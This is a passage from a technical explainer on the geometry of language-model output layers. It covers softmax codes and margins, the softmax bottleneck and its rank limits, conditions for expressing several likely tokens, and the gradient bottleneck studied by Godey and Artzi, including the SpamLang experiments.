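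- If they meet at the origin, suppose two vectors w_j and w_k are less than 90 degrees apart. The hull of all vectors except w_j contains both the origin and w_k, and therefore the whole line segment between them. The distance from w_j to this segment is the sine of the angle, which is less than 1.

A set with a positive overlap therefore always has a smallest margin below 1.

At most 2d vectors can avoid positive overlaps. *The Tammes Problem in ℝⁿ and Linear Programming Method* (2024) uses the polynomial t(t + 1), where t is an overlap, for the case of 2d vectors. If no overlap is positive, the polynomial is zero or negative for every pair of different vectors. It equals 2 for a vector paired with itself, so its sum over all K² pairs is at most 2K. That sum is also at least K²/d, because the squared overlaps add up to at least K²/d, as in the derivation of the Welch bound, and the overlaps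 add up to the squared length of the vectors' sum, which cannot be negative. So K²/d ≤ 2K, which gives K ≤ 2d. The orthoplex, which consists of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites, reaches this limit.

Softmax codes and spherical codes therefore coincide throughout the orthoplex regime. Alcala and colleagues also proved that neither has rattlers there, so every solution of the hardmax problem is self-dual.

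### The effect of temperature

For most K in this regime, many softmax codes share the same smallest margin, but their losses differ at a positive temperature. Alcala and colleagues compared these losses for the case where every context vector is aligned with its output vector. The best codes always consist of K − d mutually perpendicular simplices that together span the space. Below some temperature, the best code is the one they call low-entropy, in which one simplex has as many vectors as possible and each of the others is a pair of opposite vectors. Above a second, higher temperature, the best code is high-entropy, with the vectors divided as evenly as possible among the simplices.

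The smallest case in which the two differ is six vectors in four dimensions. The low-entropy code is a regular tetrahedron in three of the dimensions and a pair of opposite vectors along the fourth. The high-entropy code is two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. At low temperature, only each vector's nearest neighbours matter, and in both codes these are the vectors perpendicular to it. Each corner of the tetrahedron has two such neighbours and each vector of the pair has four, for a total of 16. Each vector in the two triangles has three, for a total of 18, so the low-entropy code has the lower loss.

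At high temperature, every rival class contributes noticeably to the loss. Lu and Steinerberger expanded the loss for this case and found that it depends first on the length of the vectors' sum, which is zero in both codes, and then on the sum of the squared overlaps. The second sum, which includes each vector's overlap with itself, is 9 for the two triangles and 9.33 for the tetrahedron and pair. The minimum for six vectors in four dimensions is K²/d = 9, so the triangles form a tight frame and have the lower loss. When both losses are computed exactly, the triangles are better above τ ≈ 0.51, but the difference is small. At τ = 1, the average loss is 0.936 for the triangles and 0.937 for the tetrahedron and pair.

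This comparison covers only softmax codes. At a positive temperature, some other arrangement could have a lower loss than any softmax code, and Alcala and colleagues leave that question open.

### More than 2d classes

Every vocabulary in current use has far more than 2d tokens, and no general solution exists in that range for three or more dimensions. Alcala and colleagues list as open problems whether softmax codes are always spherical codes and whether softmax codes can be determined at all for K > 2d.

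| Classes K and dimensions d | Softmax code | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| d = 2, any K ≥ 3 | regular polygon | 1 − cos(2π/K) |
| K ≤ d + 1 | simplex | K/(K − 1) |
| d + 2 ≤ K ≤ 2d | any set without positive overlaps | 1 |
| K > 2d, d ≥ 3 | no general solution | below 1 |

More recent work has not filled the last row. *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver* (2026) still uses numerical search to find better arrangements for the related Tammes problem. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) analyses several losses with unit-length vectors but assumes d is at least K.

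Lu and Steinerberger solved the opposite extreme, in which d stays fixed and K grows without limit. They required each context vector to point in the same direction as its output vector. Under this constraint, and for any fixed temperature, the vectors that minimise the loss spread evenly over the sphere, so each region's share of them is proportional to its area. They write that the cases in between, where K is finite but larger than d + 1, seem difficult.

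Even spreading is a weak condition, because random vectors also satisfy it as their number goes to infinity. A language model is nowhere near that limit. Dividing the sphere in 4,096 dimensions by the sign of each coordinate gives 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ equal regions, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens leaves almost all of them empty.

### The margin at the size of a real vocabulary

Nobody knows the softmax code for a real vocabulary, but its margin is easy to estimate. Jiang and colleagues proved general lower and upper bounds on the margin, which are about 0.50 and 2.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, with its 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens. The upper bound doesn't help here because the margin cannot exceed 1 anyway.

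The lower bound comes from a procedure that keeps adding vectors further than a chosen distance from all the earlier ones until none are left. Caps with this radius around the chosen vectors then cover the whole sphere, so there must be many of them. For Llama's sizes, this guarantees a pairwise distance of just under 1, so the bound, which is half the square of that distance, is just under 0.5. The number of tokens hardly matters in so many dimensions, and even a billion would lower the bound only to 0.49.

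A simpler calculation gives a much better figure. The context vector for token k may point in any direction, and if it points along w_k, its lead over token j is 1 minus their overlap. Since the best context vector does at least as well,

smallest margin ≥ 1 − largest signed overlap.

Jiang and colleagues use this inequality in their own proof. For 128,256 random output vectors in 4,096 dimensions, Llama's sizes, the largest signed overlap is at most about 0.106, so the smallest margin is at least about 0.89. The Kerdock construction's overlaps never exceed 1/64, so its smallest margin is at least 0.984. The best possible smallest margin is below 1, because this many vectors cannot all avoid positive overlaps in 4,096 dimensions. If softmax codes are always self-dual spherical codes, Levenshtein's limit on overlaps lowers this upper bound to about 0.994.

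By this measure, a random arrangement already achieves about nine-tenths of the maximum possible. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer dimensions, the same inequality guarantees random vectors a margin of about 0.77. A trained model whose smallest margin is close to 1 has therefore not necessarily learned a softmax code. A much smaller margin would be more informative, because it would mean that some tokens are far closer together than they would be in a random arrangement.

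### How low the temperature has to be

The softmax code is the best arrangement only in the limit of zero temperature, and a large vocabulary makes that limit hard to reach. In the proof that leads to the hardmax problem, the error terms on the two sides are about 11.8τ and 23.5τ for Llama's vocabulary, even with a single example per token. At a logit scale of 20 (τ = 0.05), they are about 0.6 and 1.2, while the smallest margins of a random set and a softmax code differ by only about 0.1. The proof therefore does not show which has the lower loss at that temperature.

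Comparing the weights of the rivals leads to the same conclusion. In a random arrangement, a rival with an overlap of 0.106 would outweigh all the others together only at a logit scale above about 130 (τ below 0.008), whereas confident predictions need a scale of only about 16.

At ordinary scales, the loss therefore depends mainly on the average squared overlap, as it does for the two triangles at high temperature. Random vectors already come close to the minimum. With a logit scale of 20, replacing them with a tight frame would reduce the loss by only a fraction of a percent. So many different arrangements of a vocabulary are almost equally good, provided that all vectors have the same length, all tokens are equally frequent and each context has one correct token.

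### Experiments with image classifiers

To test their prediction, Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a small image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 with only ten feature dimensions. They kept all feature and output vectors at length 1. The features of each class shrank towards their mean, and the output vectors aligned with the class means. At low temperatures, the smallest margin approached the best value that a separate numerical optimisation had found, and test accuracy was higher.

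Two other types of network behaved similarly. So did networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on 500,000 face images of 10,000 people. The Tiny ImageNet networks had ten dimensions and the face networks had 512, so both had about 20 classes per dimension, compared with 31 tokens per dimension in Llama 3.1 8B. The face networks reached larger margins at lower temperatures.

The CIFAR100 test is harder to pass than the same test would be at a language model's size. In ten dimensions, a random set of 100 vectors typically contains a pair with an overlap of nearly 0.9, so training has to move the vectors a long way to reach a good margin. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors would nearly pass the test without training.

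In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, d, of a larger network, a ResNet-50, on the thousand classes of ImageNet. As d shrank, test accuracy and the best possible margin both fell slowly, in curves of similar shape. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for using the margin to choose d, and note that the d needed for a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. But narrowing a network also limits it in other ways, so the similar curves do not establish that the smaller margin caused the loss of accuracy.

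They also tested self-duality by replacing the trained output vectors with running averages of the class means. Accuracy on CIFAR100 was about the same as with ordinary training. For the face dataset, the replacement removes 31% of a ResNet18's trainable parameters.

### Weight decay and other descriptions

Training usually penalises long vectors through weight decay instead of fixing their lengths. When Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with weight decay on 30 classes in two dimensions, the class means had different lengths and were unevenly spaced around the circle. Each output vector still pointed in the same direction as its class mean, but the ratio of their lengths varied from class to class. With fixed lengths, the same network produced evenly spaced vectors. The unconstrained features model showed the same contrast, so the uneven result does not come from a limitation of the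 network. When classes outnumber dimensions, then, a solution for unit vectors doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different generalisation in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*. They hypothesised that the class means have equal lengths and that their directions minimise a total energy, like points repelling each other on a sphere. The energy of a pair can be, for example, 1 divided by a power of the distance between its points. They proved that the minimum is the simplex for K up to d + 1 and the orthoplex for K = 2d, and that the points spread evenly over the sphere as K goes to infinity.

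The energy sums over all pairs, whereas a softmax code depends only on the smallest margin. Outside the special cases, the best arrangement can therefore change with the power chosen, and the hypothesis does not specify which power to use. At very high powers, the closest pair dominates the sum, and the arrangement that minimises the energy approaches a spherical code.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a network with two feature dimensions on the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The final average energy was very close to the minimum of 0.917, which is reached when the ten points are equally spaced. Jiang and colleagues saw uneven spacing, but their network had 30 classes to fit around the circle. They also found uneven lengths, which would not affect the energy because it depends only on direction.

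In a further test on CIFAR100 with 64 and 128 dimensions, the energy of the output vectors was close to its minimum from the start of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that standard random initialisation already spreads the vectors almost evenly, so a low final energy in many dimensions is weak evidence that training produced the arrangement.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, call the resulting arrangement a Grassmannian frame, which they define as a set of unit vectors whose largest absolute overlap is as small as possible. But their theorem concerns the largest signed overlap, which is minimised by a spherical code. For four vectors in the plane, the spherical code is a square. Its largest signed overlap is 0, the lowest possible, but its opposite corners have an absolute overlap of 1, the highest possible. A Grassmannian frame would place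 the vectors along four lines 45 degrees apart, with a largest absolute overlap of 0.71. The square is better for cross-entropy because softmax gives opposite vectors the least weight.

Gao and colleagues' theorem covers gradient descent with weight decay. The vectors reach the spherical code only as the weight decay approaches zero and their lengths grow without limit. Longer vectors raise the logit scale just as a lower temperature does, so this limit resembles the zero-temperature limit of Jiang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also assume suitably chosen training parameters. They prove that the output vectors are self-dual for any number of classes, which Jiang and colleagues could prove only in the solved cases. The theorem does not contradict the unequal lengths in their experiments, where the weight decay was not vanishingly small.

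## Which predictions can a low-dimensional output layer not express?

The softmax codes of the last section are best when every context has one correct next token, but many contexts have several. After "She poured herself a cup of", a good model should divide most of its probability among "tea", "coffee" and a few other words. The model must set V probabilities using only the d numbers in the context vector, so it cannot express some distributions when V exceeds d + 1.

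### The softmax bottleneck

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derived this limit by treating a language model as a matrix factorisation. If the context vectors of N contexts are the rows of an N × d matrix H, the logits of every token in every context form the N × V matrix HWᵀ. Both H and W have d columns, so the rank of this product is at most d, however many contexts there are.

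The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token in a given context. In matrix form,

log P = HWᵀ − c1ᵀ,

where c lists the N log-denominators and 1 is the vector of V ones. The second term has rank 1, so log P has rank at most d + 1. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. A better network in front of the output layer cannot help, because it only changes H.

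Some choice of d-dimensional context and output vectors reproduces every true distribution if and only if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank at most d after each row's average is subtracted from its entries. Each row of the centered matrix sums to zero, so its rank is at most V − 1. A model with V − 1 hidden dimensions, the same number as a simplex with V vertices, could therefore produce any set of distributions without zero probabilities.

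Here is a small case that fails. Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary consists of "Paris" at (1, 0), "Italy" at (−1, 0), "France" at (0, 1) and "Rome" at (0, −1). The step from "France" to "Paris" equals the step from "Italy" to "Rome", as one might expect of countries and their capitals. The vectors of "Paris" and "Italy" therefore have the same sum as those of "France" and "Rome", and so do their logits in every context. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

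p(Paris) · p(Italy) = p(France) · p(Rome).

After "She couldn't decide between Paris and Italy, but finally chose", the model should give "Paris" and "Italy" a probability of nearly one half each. But if each has probability p, the probabilities of the other two words have product p², so their sum is at least 2p. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so p cannot exceed 1/4.

Whenever the vocabulary has more than d + 1 tokens, the model's probabilities satisfy equations of this kind, though these usually involve many tokens and unequal exponents. At least V − 1 − d of the equations are independent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities satisfy at least 124,159 independent equations after every possible text.

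### One likely token

Rank is a strict standard because it counts every direction needed to match the log-probabilities exactly, however small the error would be without it. Lowering a rare token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion changes its log-probability by 6.9 but hardly affects the loss. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) therefore also considered two looser standards: the lowest cross-entropy a model can reach and whether it correctly identifies the most likely token.

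The number of dimensions needed can differ greatly between these standards. Suppose each of V contexts is followed by its own token with probability 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the other tokens. The log-probability matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so matching it exactly takes V − 1 dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to give every correct token probability 0.99 if the other probabilities don't have to match.

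A two-dimensional output layer can match the most likely token of any distribution, along with that token's probability if it is below 1. Suppose the output vectors lie at different points on a circle centred at the origin, and the context vector points in the same direction as the output vector of token k. Token k then has the highest logit. As the context vector grows from length zero, the probability of token k rises continuously from 1/V towards 1. This covers every case because the most likely token in any distribution has a probability of at least 1/V. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove a result of this kind and conclude that the rank limit does not, in principle, affect a model that always outputs its most likely token.

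This arrangement needs a very large logit scale, about a billion for Llama's vocabulary, as calculated earlier. It also gives no control over the remaining probability, most of which goes to the chosen token's two neighbours on the circle.

### Tokens that can never rank first

If the output vectors lie on a circle, each one is a corner of their convex hull. But a vector inside the hull is a weighted average of other output vectors, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. That logit can't be higher than all of the others, so the token can never be the model's most likely prediction.

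The three-token example at the start had "time" at (1, 1), "hill" at (1, −1) and "the" at (−1, 2). If we add a fourth token at (0.5, 0.5), its vector is a weighted average of those three, with weights 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. For the context vector (2, 1), the fourth token's logit is 1.5, half that of "time". No context vector can raise the fourth token's probability above about 0.253.

If all output vectors are different and have the same length, every token can be ranked first. A weighted average of two or more different vectors of equal length is always shorter than the vectors themselves, so no output vector lies in the convex hull of the others. Every token therefore has a positive one-vs-rest margin, and a context vector that points in the same direction as a token's output vector ranks that token first.

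Only tokens with unusually short output vectors risk never being ranked first, and in high dimensions the vectors have to be very short. Suppose that all the other output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. If we scale a token's own vector to length 1 and use it as the context vector, the token ranks first when its original vector is longer than the largest inner product between the scaled vector and the other output vectors. For Llama's sizes, that inner product is at most about √(2 ln V / d), or 0.076, so a vector with 8% of the usual length is long enough. For GPT-2 Small, the figure is 17%.

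Demeter and colleagues (2020) reported that some small language models contain tokens that cannot rank first. Grivas and colleagues (2022) looked for such tokens in larger public models and found them in none of the seven language models and only 13 of the 143 translation models they checked. The tokens they found were infrequent and mostly noise.

### Several likely tokens

Two dimensions are enough for one likely token, but several likely tokens require more. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, found the exact number for distributions that give k tokens a probability of 1/k each and all others zero. If V is at least 2k + 2 and at least d + 1, a single set of output vectors can produce every such distribution if and only if

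d ≥ 2k.

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "produce" here means to approach a distribution as the logits are scaled up without limit. As the scale grows, all the probability goes to the tokens with the highest logit, split equally if several tie. The context vector therefore has to make the k chosen tokens tie for the highest logit.

Geometrically, the k chosen output vectors must form a face of the convex hull, which means that some flat surface touches the hull at those vectors and leaves all the others on one side. A single vector must be a corner, and two vectors must be the ends of an edge. A cube fails for k = 2 because no edge joins opposite corners. In a tetrahedron, an edge joins every pair of corners, but no three-dimensional solid with five or more corners has this property. In four dimensions, shapes with any number of corners can have it.

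To show that 2k dimensions are enough, Zucchet and colleagues use a construction by the mathematician David Gale. Give each token j a different number t_j and the output vector

w_j = (t_j, t_j², …, t_j^d).

The inner product of w_j with a context vector is then a polynomial in t_j whose coefficients are the entries of the context vector. Let S be the set of k chosen tokens, and let r(t) be the product of (t − t_i)² over all i in S. This polynomial has degree 2k and is zero at the chosen tokens and positive at all others. If d is at least 2k, there is a context vector that gives every token j the logit r(0) − r(t_j), which equals r(0) for the chosen tokens and is lower for all others.

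The construction also works for unequal probabilities if we add a second polynomial that equals ln p_j at each chosen token j and keep it fixed while the logit scale of the first grows. The probabilities of the k chosen tokens then approach the values p_j, and those of the other tokens still approach zero.

For the converse, suppose d is at most 2k − 1 and take any d + 2 output vectors. By Radon's theorem, they split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. The smaller group has at most k members. Add other tokens until it has exactly k, but leave out at least one token with positive weight in the other group's mixture for the shared point. Now suppose some context vector makes these k tokens tie for first place, with every other token lower. The shared point is a mixture of the tied tokens' vectors, so its inner product with the context vector equals the top logit. But the point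 is also a mixture that includes the vector of a token with a lower logit, so the same inner product must be less than the top logit. This is a contradiction, so no context vector can make exactly these k tokens tie for first place.

With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, suitable output vectors could therefore produce an even split over any set of up to 2,048 tokens. With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the limit is 384 tokens. Few contexts in ordinary text have that many likely continuations. However, the theorem assumes no limit on logit scale and perfectly precise context vectors. It also concerns the best possible output vectors, so a trained model's vectors may do much worse.

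### A word in between

According to Zucchet and colleagues' summary of Chang and McCallum (2022), a single context vector cannot give several words a high probability if their output vectors surround those of other, interfering words.

Suppose three tokens have output vectors of length 1 in one plane, at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, and the two outer tokens should be equally likely in some context. The outer vectors add up to √3 times the middle one, so if both outer tokens have logit z, the middle token has logit 2z/√3, or about 1.15z. At z = 10, the middle token gets 4.7 times the probability of either outer token, even though it may be impossible in that context. If z is negative, the middle token ranks below the outer two, but all three then rank below most of the vocabulary.

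The output layer can rank any of the three tokens first, but it can't express a choice between only the outer two. Extra dimensions help only if training moves the middle vector out of the plane. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions would almost never line up like this, so the problem comes from the regular relations between words that a model learns, such as the one between countries and capitals.

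### Accurate probabilities for the top tokens

Developers often let a model choose only among its most likely tokens, so errors in the probabilities of less likely tokens may not matter much. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved that even a random output matrix can get the probabilities of a fairly large number of top tokens right at once. Their experiments with random and trained matrices supported this result. They also derived upper bounds on the number of probabilities that any trained matrix can specify.

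A rough calculation suggests how large the number is. Suppose the output vectors are random, with length 1, and k tokens should be equally likely. As long as k is less than d, one can solve for the shortest context vector that gives all k of them the logit z. The other tokens' logits are then approximately normal, with mean 0 and variance kz²/(d − k). The chosen tokens have a combined weight of ke^z, and the others have about V · exp(kz²/2(d − k)). With the best choice of z, the chosen tokens outweigh the others if

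d − k > 2k ln(V/k).

This condition allows about 310 tokens for Llama's sizes and about 50 for GPT-2 Small's. If other tokens may receive at most 1% of the probability, the limits fall to about 175 and 30. For k = 1, the condition is almost the same as the earlier one, d > 2 ln V. The same method works for unequal probabilities, because one can solve for any k logits.

These numbers are far below 2,048 and 384, but they require no special arrangement of the output vectors. Zucchet and colleagues proved a related result for random output vectors. If d is at least a constant times k ln(V/k), the predictions stay close to the target even when the context vector has small errors, as it would in a real network.

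These results show that good context vectors exist, but a network also has to compute them. Solving for the k logits involves inverting a matrix that differs for every set of tokens, and the forum post *neural networks learn bloom filters* argues that a trained network is unlikely to do this. The post describes a small network that learned another way to divide probability almost evenly among a given set of tokens, drawn from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width.

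The network assigned each token its own small, random-looking set of coordinates. Given a list of likely tokens, its hidden layer marked every coordinate that belonged to any of them, and a token got the highest logit if all its coordinates were marked. Occasionally an unrelated token's coordinates were all marked too, and it received the same probability as the likely tokens. A data structure that stores a set this way, with occasional false positives, is called a Bloom filter. There is no evidence that language models use one, but the experiment shows that gradient descent can find a workable method in a simple case.

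### Does the limit matter in practice?

Yang and colleagues suspected that the log-probability matrix of natural language has a very high rank, because predictions depend on context in many subtle ways. For example, "North" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They added that if the rank were only a few hundred, a few hundred basic patterns would have to generate all meanings by addition and subtraction, and that linguists know of no such patterns. Both arguments concern exact rank, so we can't use them to estimate how much loss a low-rank approximation would cause.

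"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also introduced a model without this rank limit, called a mixture of softmaxes. It computes several context vectors for each text, applies a softmax to each, and averages the resulting probabilities. The resulting matrix of log probabilities, with one row per text, can have any rank. Averaging the context vectors before a single softmax would not remove the limit, because the result is just another context vector. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the mixture lowered test perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4, a reduction in loss of about 0.05, with slightly fewer parameters. The mixture changes more than the rank, so the gain cannot be attributed to expressiveness alone.

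*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the limit directly. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts in the training data of the Pythia language models. Izzo then fitted these distributions with context vectors and output vectors of 2,560 dimensions, the size used in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both sets of vectors were free variables, as in the unconstrained features model, so the only restriction was the rank.

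The fit was far closer to the counted distributions than the predictions of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. For these contexts, most of the models' error must therefore come from something other than the rank limit.

The main weakness, as Izzo points out, is the small sample. A model makes about 300 billion predictions during training, and a rank that is sufficient for 84,000 contexts may not be sufficient for all of them. The sampled contexts are common, together occurring about 254 billion times in the data, but they may also be easier than average to fit. Long repeated strings tend to come from duplicated passages with only one continuation, and two dimensions are enough for those.

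*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that trained models' logits, which have low rank by construction for single tokens, remain low-dimensional over longer continuations. This is a property of the models and does not show whether language itself has low rank.

Godey and Artzi tested how the rank of the output matrix affects training. They trained eight models with about two billion parameters each, a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and the same 4,096-dimensional network. They varied the rank from 32 to 4,096 by factoring the output matrix through a layer of that width. Every increase in rank lowered the loss. The full-rank model needed 700 million tokens of text to reach the loss that the rank-32 model had after 11 billion.

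This is good evidence that a low rank slows training, because the rest of the network was the same and the parameter counts differed by only about a tenth. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked expressiveness. No output layer of rank 32 can produce every even split over more than 16 tokens, so limited expressiveness may well have mattered at that rank. But the average benchmark score rose by 0.55 points between ranks 2,048 and 4,096, although a rank of 2,048 is in principle enough for any 1,024 likely tokens. Godey and Artzi attribute the slower training mainly to gradient being lost as it passes back through the output layer.

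Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text generated from the word statistics of TinyStories, so they knew the true probability of every next word. A larger hidden dimension improved predictions mainly in contexts with many plausible next words and made almost no difference where the next word was nearly certain. This fits the 2k theorem, but it cannot establish that the models had run out of dimensions. Training on the full true distribution, instead of one sampled word at a time, had the same selective effect, and that does not change what the models can express.

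New output layers have also improved results, but the reasons are hard to separate. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces the single large softmax with several smaller ones, each predicting part of a code for the next token. With one billion parameters, the model predicted the last word of a passage correctly 35.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a standard model with an equally large embedding matrix. But tokens in this design also share parameters, which may help the model learn rare words.

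*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) keeps the usual output layer and adds a second one that can copy any earlier token. The copying layer chooses among positions instead of vocabulary entries, so the fixed output matrix does not limit it. The largest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached the final loss of a comparable standard model 1.25 times faster and also improved at predicting tokens that it did not copy. Godey and Artzi again attribute most of the improvement to better gradients rather than to the wider range of distributions the model can express.

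## Can training find a good arrangement?

When each context has one correct next token, a few dozen dimensions are enough in principle to separate a whole vocabulary, but training still has to find suitable vectors. In March 2026 Godey and Artzi argued that the output layer makes this harder because it passes only a small part of each prediction's error back to the rest of the network, a problem they call the gradient bottleneck.

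### From V errors to d numbers

Let y be a list of V numbers, with 1 for the token that actually followed and 0 for every other token. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is

g = p − y,

which is known as the logit gradient. In the three-token example from the start, the model gives "time", "hill" and "the" probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If "time" follows, g is (−0.16, 0.11, 0.04). Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the logit of "time" up and the other two down.

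The network that computes the context vector does not receive all of g. It receives

Wᵀg = Σ_j g_j w_j,

which has only d components. One can split g into a part that lies in the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of W and a part perpendicular to that space. Multiplying the perpendicular part by Wᵀ gives zero, so it has no influence on the context vector.

Sometimes none of the error reaches the context vector. In the earlier example with four words, "Paris" and "Italy" have opposite output vectors, and so do "France" and "Rome". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 1/4 in a context where "Paris" and "Italy" should have 1/2 each. The average g over many such texts is −1/4 for "Paris" and "Italy" and 1/4 for the other two. The opposite vectors cancel, so Wᵀg is zero and the context vector doesn't move.

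But no other context vector would have been better, because with these output vectors "Paris" and "Italy" cannot both exceed 1/4. More generally, a small change δ to the context vector changes the logits by Wδ, which is always perpendicular to the discarded part of g. The discarded part therefore describes only corrections that changing the context vector could not produce while the output vectors stayed fixed.

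### The rank of a training step

For a batch of N contexts, stack the logit gradients into an N × V matrix G. If we treat the context vectors as free variables and leave out constant factors, a gradient step with learning rate η changes H by −ηGW and W by −ηGᵀH. To first order in η, the logit matrix HWᵀ then changes by

−η(GWWᵀ + HHᵀG).

The first term has rank at most d because W has d columns, and the second has rank at most d because H does. The sum has rank at most 2d, which is 8,192 for Llama 3.1 8B.

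Changing the logits directly would give −ηG, whose rank can be far higher. Godey and Artzi proved this for data in which many tokens are each the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" might be after "down-to-". Choosing one such context for each of these tokens, and keeping only those tokens' columns of G, gives a square matrix. Each row has one negative entry, for the right token, and its magnitude exceeds the sum of the positive entries unless the columns cover the entire vocabulary. When it does, the matrix has full rank. If every token qualifies, the rank is V − 1, or 128,255 for Llama.

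However, the limit of 2d is weak evidence of a problem with gradient descent, because it follows from the same rank limit that restricts expressiveness. The logit matrix has rank at most d both before and after a step, so the change has rank at most 2d. The same bound applies to the difference between the logit matrices of any two models with hidden dimension d, regardless of how they were trained.

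### How much of the gradient is lost?

In *Gradient Bottleneck*, the documentation for a set of models they released, Godey and Artzi summarise measurements on five model families: GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The discarded part of the logit gradient had 95–99% of the full gradient's length. The cosine between the surviving part and the full gradient was only about 0.1 to 0.3.

The two figures agree, because the lengths of perpendicular parts combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the discarded part has 95% of the total length, the surviving part has √(1 − 0.95²), or 31%, and if it has 99%, the surviving part has 14%. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026), a reply to Godey and Artzi, wrongly gives the surviving share of the length as 1–5%.

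The matrix dimensions alone predict a loss of about this size. A random d-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction d/V of a vector's squared length. For Llama 3.1 8B this fraction is 1/31, so the surviving part has 18% of the original length and the discarded part has 98%. Godey and Artzi note that trained output layers behave like random projections and do not preserve the gradient's dominant directions. In principle, a layer could preserve more of the gradient. For one Pythia model, Godey and Artzi found that fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70% of the gradient's length.

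### Would the lost part have helped?

Suppose the output vectors have length 1 and random directions, and training has barely begun, so g is close to −1 for the right token and 0 for all others. A gradient step then moves the context vector towards the right token's output vector. If it moves a distance of 1, the right token's logit rises by 1, and every other logit changes by the overlap between that token's output vector and the right token's, typically 1/√d.

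For Llama's sizes, the right logit moves 64 times as far as a typical wrong one. But there are 128,255 wrong tokens, and the combined length of their logit changes is 5.6 times that of the right token's. The cosine with the ideal step is therefore only about 0.18, well within the measured range. The step loses most of the gradient's length, but if the context vector keeps moving in the same direction to a logit scale of 20, the right token's probability still reaches 0.9997, as calculated earlier.

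This also affects another of Godey and Artzi's tests. On batches of 1,024 tokens, they compared the drop in loss from changing the logits directly with the drop from moving the context vectors along their gradient. Moving the context vectors was orders of magnitude less efficient, though the gap was smaller in models with more dimensions. They compared changes of equal length in the logits, so the many small changes to wrong tokens counted against moving the context vectors even where they did little harm. Changing the logits directly would also improve predictions only for that batch, not for any other text.

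Real output vectors are not random, and this calculation understates the interference between related tokens. Godey and Artzi examined the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907" in several GPT-2 models. The signal for "May" also raised other months, which are plausible there, and the implausible "Might", "Must" and "Mayhem". Undoing such side effects takes further training examples.

The discarded part still affects training. The gradient for token j's output vector is g_j h, so each component of g updates its own token's output vector. Murugan tested this in a small byte-level text model by removing the discarded part from the updates to the output vectors and changing nothing else. The validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

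### SpamLang

Godey and Artzi's clearest example of failed learning uses an artificial language called SpamLang. Each sequence is one token, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and repeated 64 times. After the first position, a model only has to predict the same token again.

The experiment used transformers with 30 layers, a hidden dimension of 576, and about 106 million parameters outside the embeddings. The vocabulary size V ranged from 1,024 to 131,072, and the learning rate also varied. Each run had 5,000 steps of 128 sequences, or about 41 million tokens. The models learned the pattern with small vocabularies but failed with the largest ones. Using the same vectors for input and output made little difference. In a later rerun by Godey and Artzi with vocabularies of up to 512,000 tokens, a standard model reached only 34% accuracy at the largest size.

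Lack of expressiveness cannot explain the failure, because 576 dimensions are far more than even random output vectors would need. SpamLang also nearly meets the conditions under which theory predicts a softmax code, since all tokens are equally frequent and nearly every context has one correct continuation. But that theory describes the lowest possible loss and does not show that training reaches it in a given number of steps. Zhu and colleagues proved that training has no poor local minima, but their proof requires more dimensions than classes, so it does not cover a vocabulary larger than the hidden dimension.

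SpamLang is also an extreme case for the gradient. At the start of training all tokens are equally likely, so the average squared error is the same in every zero-sum direction, and no choice of output vectors can preserve more than a fraction d/(V − 1) of the squared error. Measured by length, at most 75% of the gradient remains for 1,024 tokens and at most 7% for 131,072.

The larger vocabularies also have fewer examples per token. Murugan points out that 41 million training tokens in sequences of 64 give an average of about 4.9 sequences per vocabulary token when the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens. The average is 625 for a vocabulary of 1,024. If tokens were drawn at random, about 1,000 tokens in the largest vocabulary would never appear in training.

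To see whether repetition within a sequence helps, Murugan trained a model consisting of an embedding and a linear layer to map each token to another according to a fixed shuffled list. With four sequences per token, the loss was 4.45 whether each sequence had one position or 64. With the total number of positions fixed at 131,072, accuracy was 100% with one position per sequence and 27% with 64.

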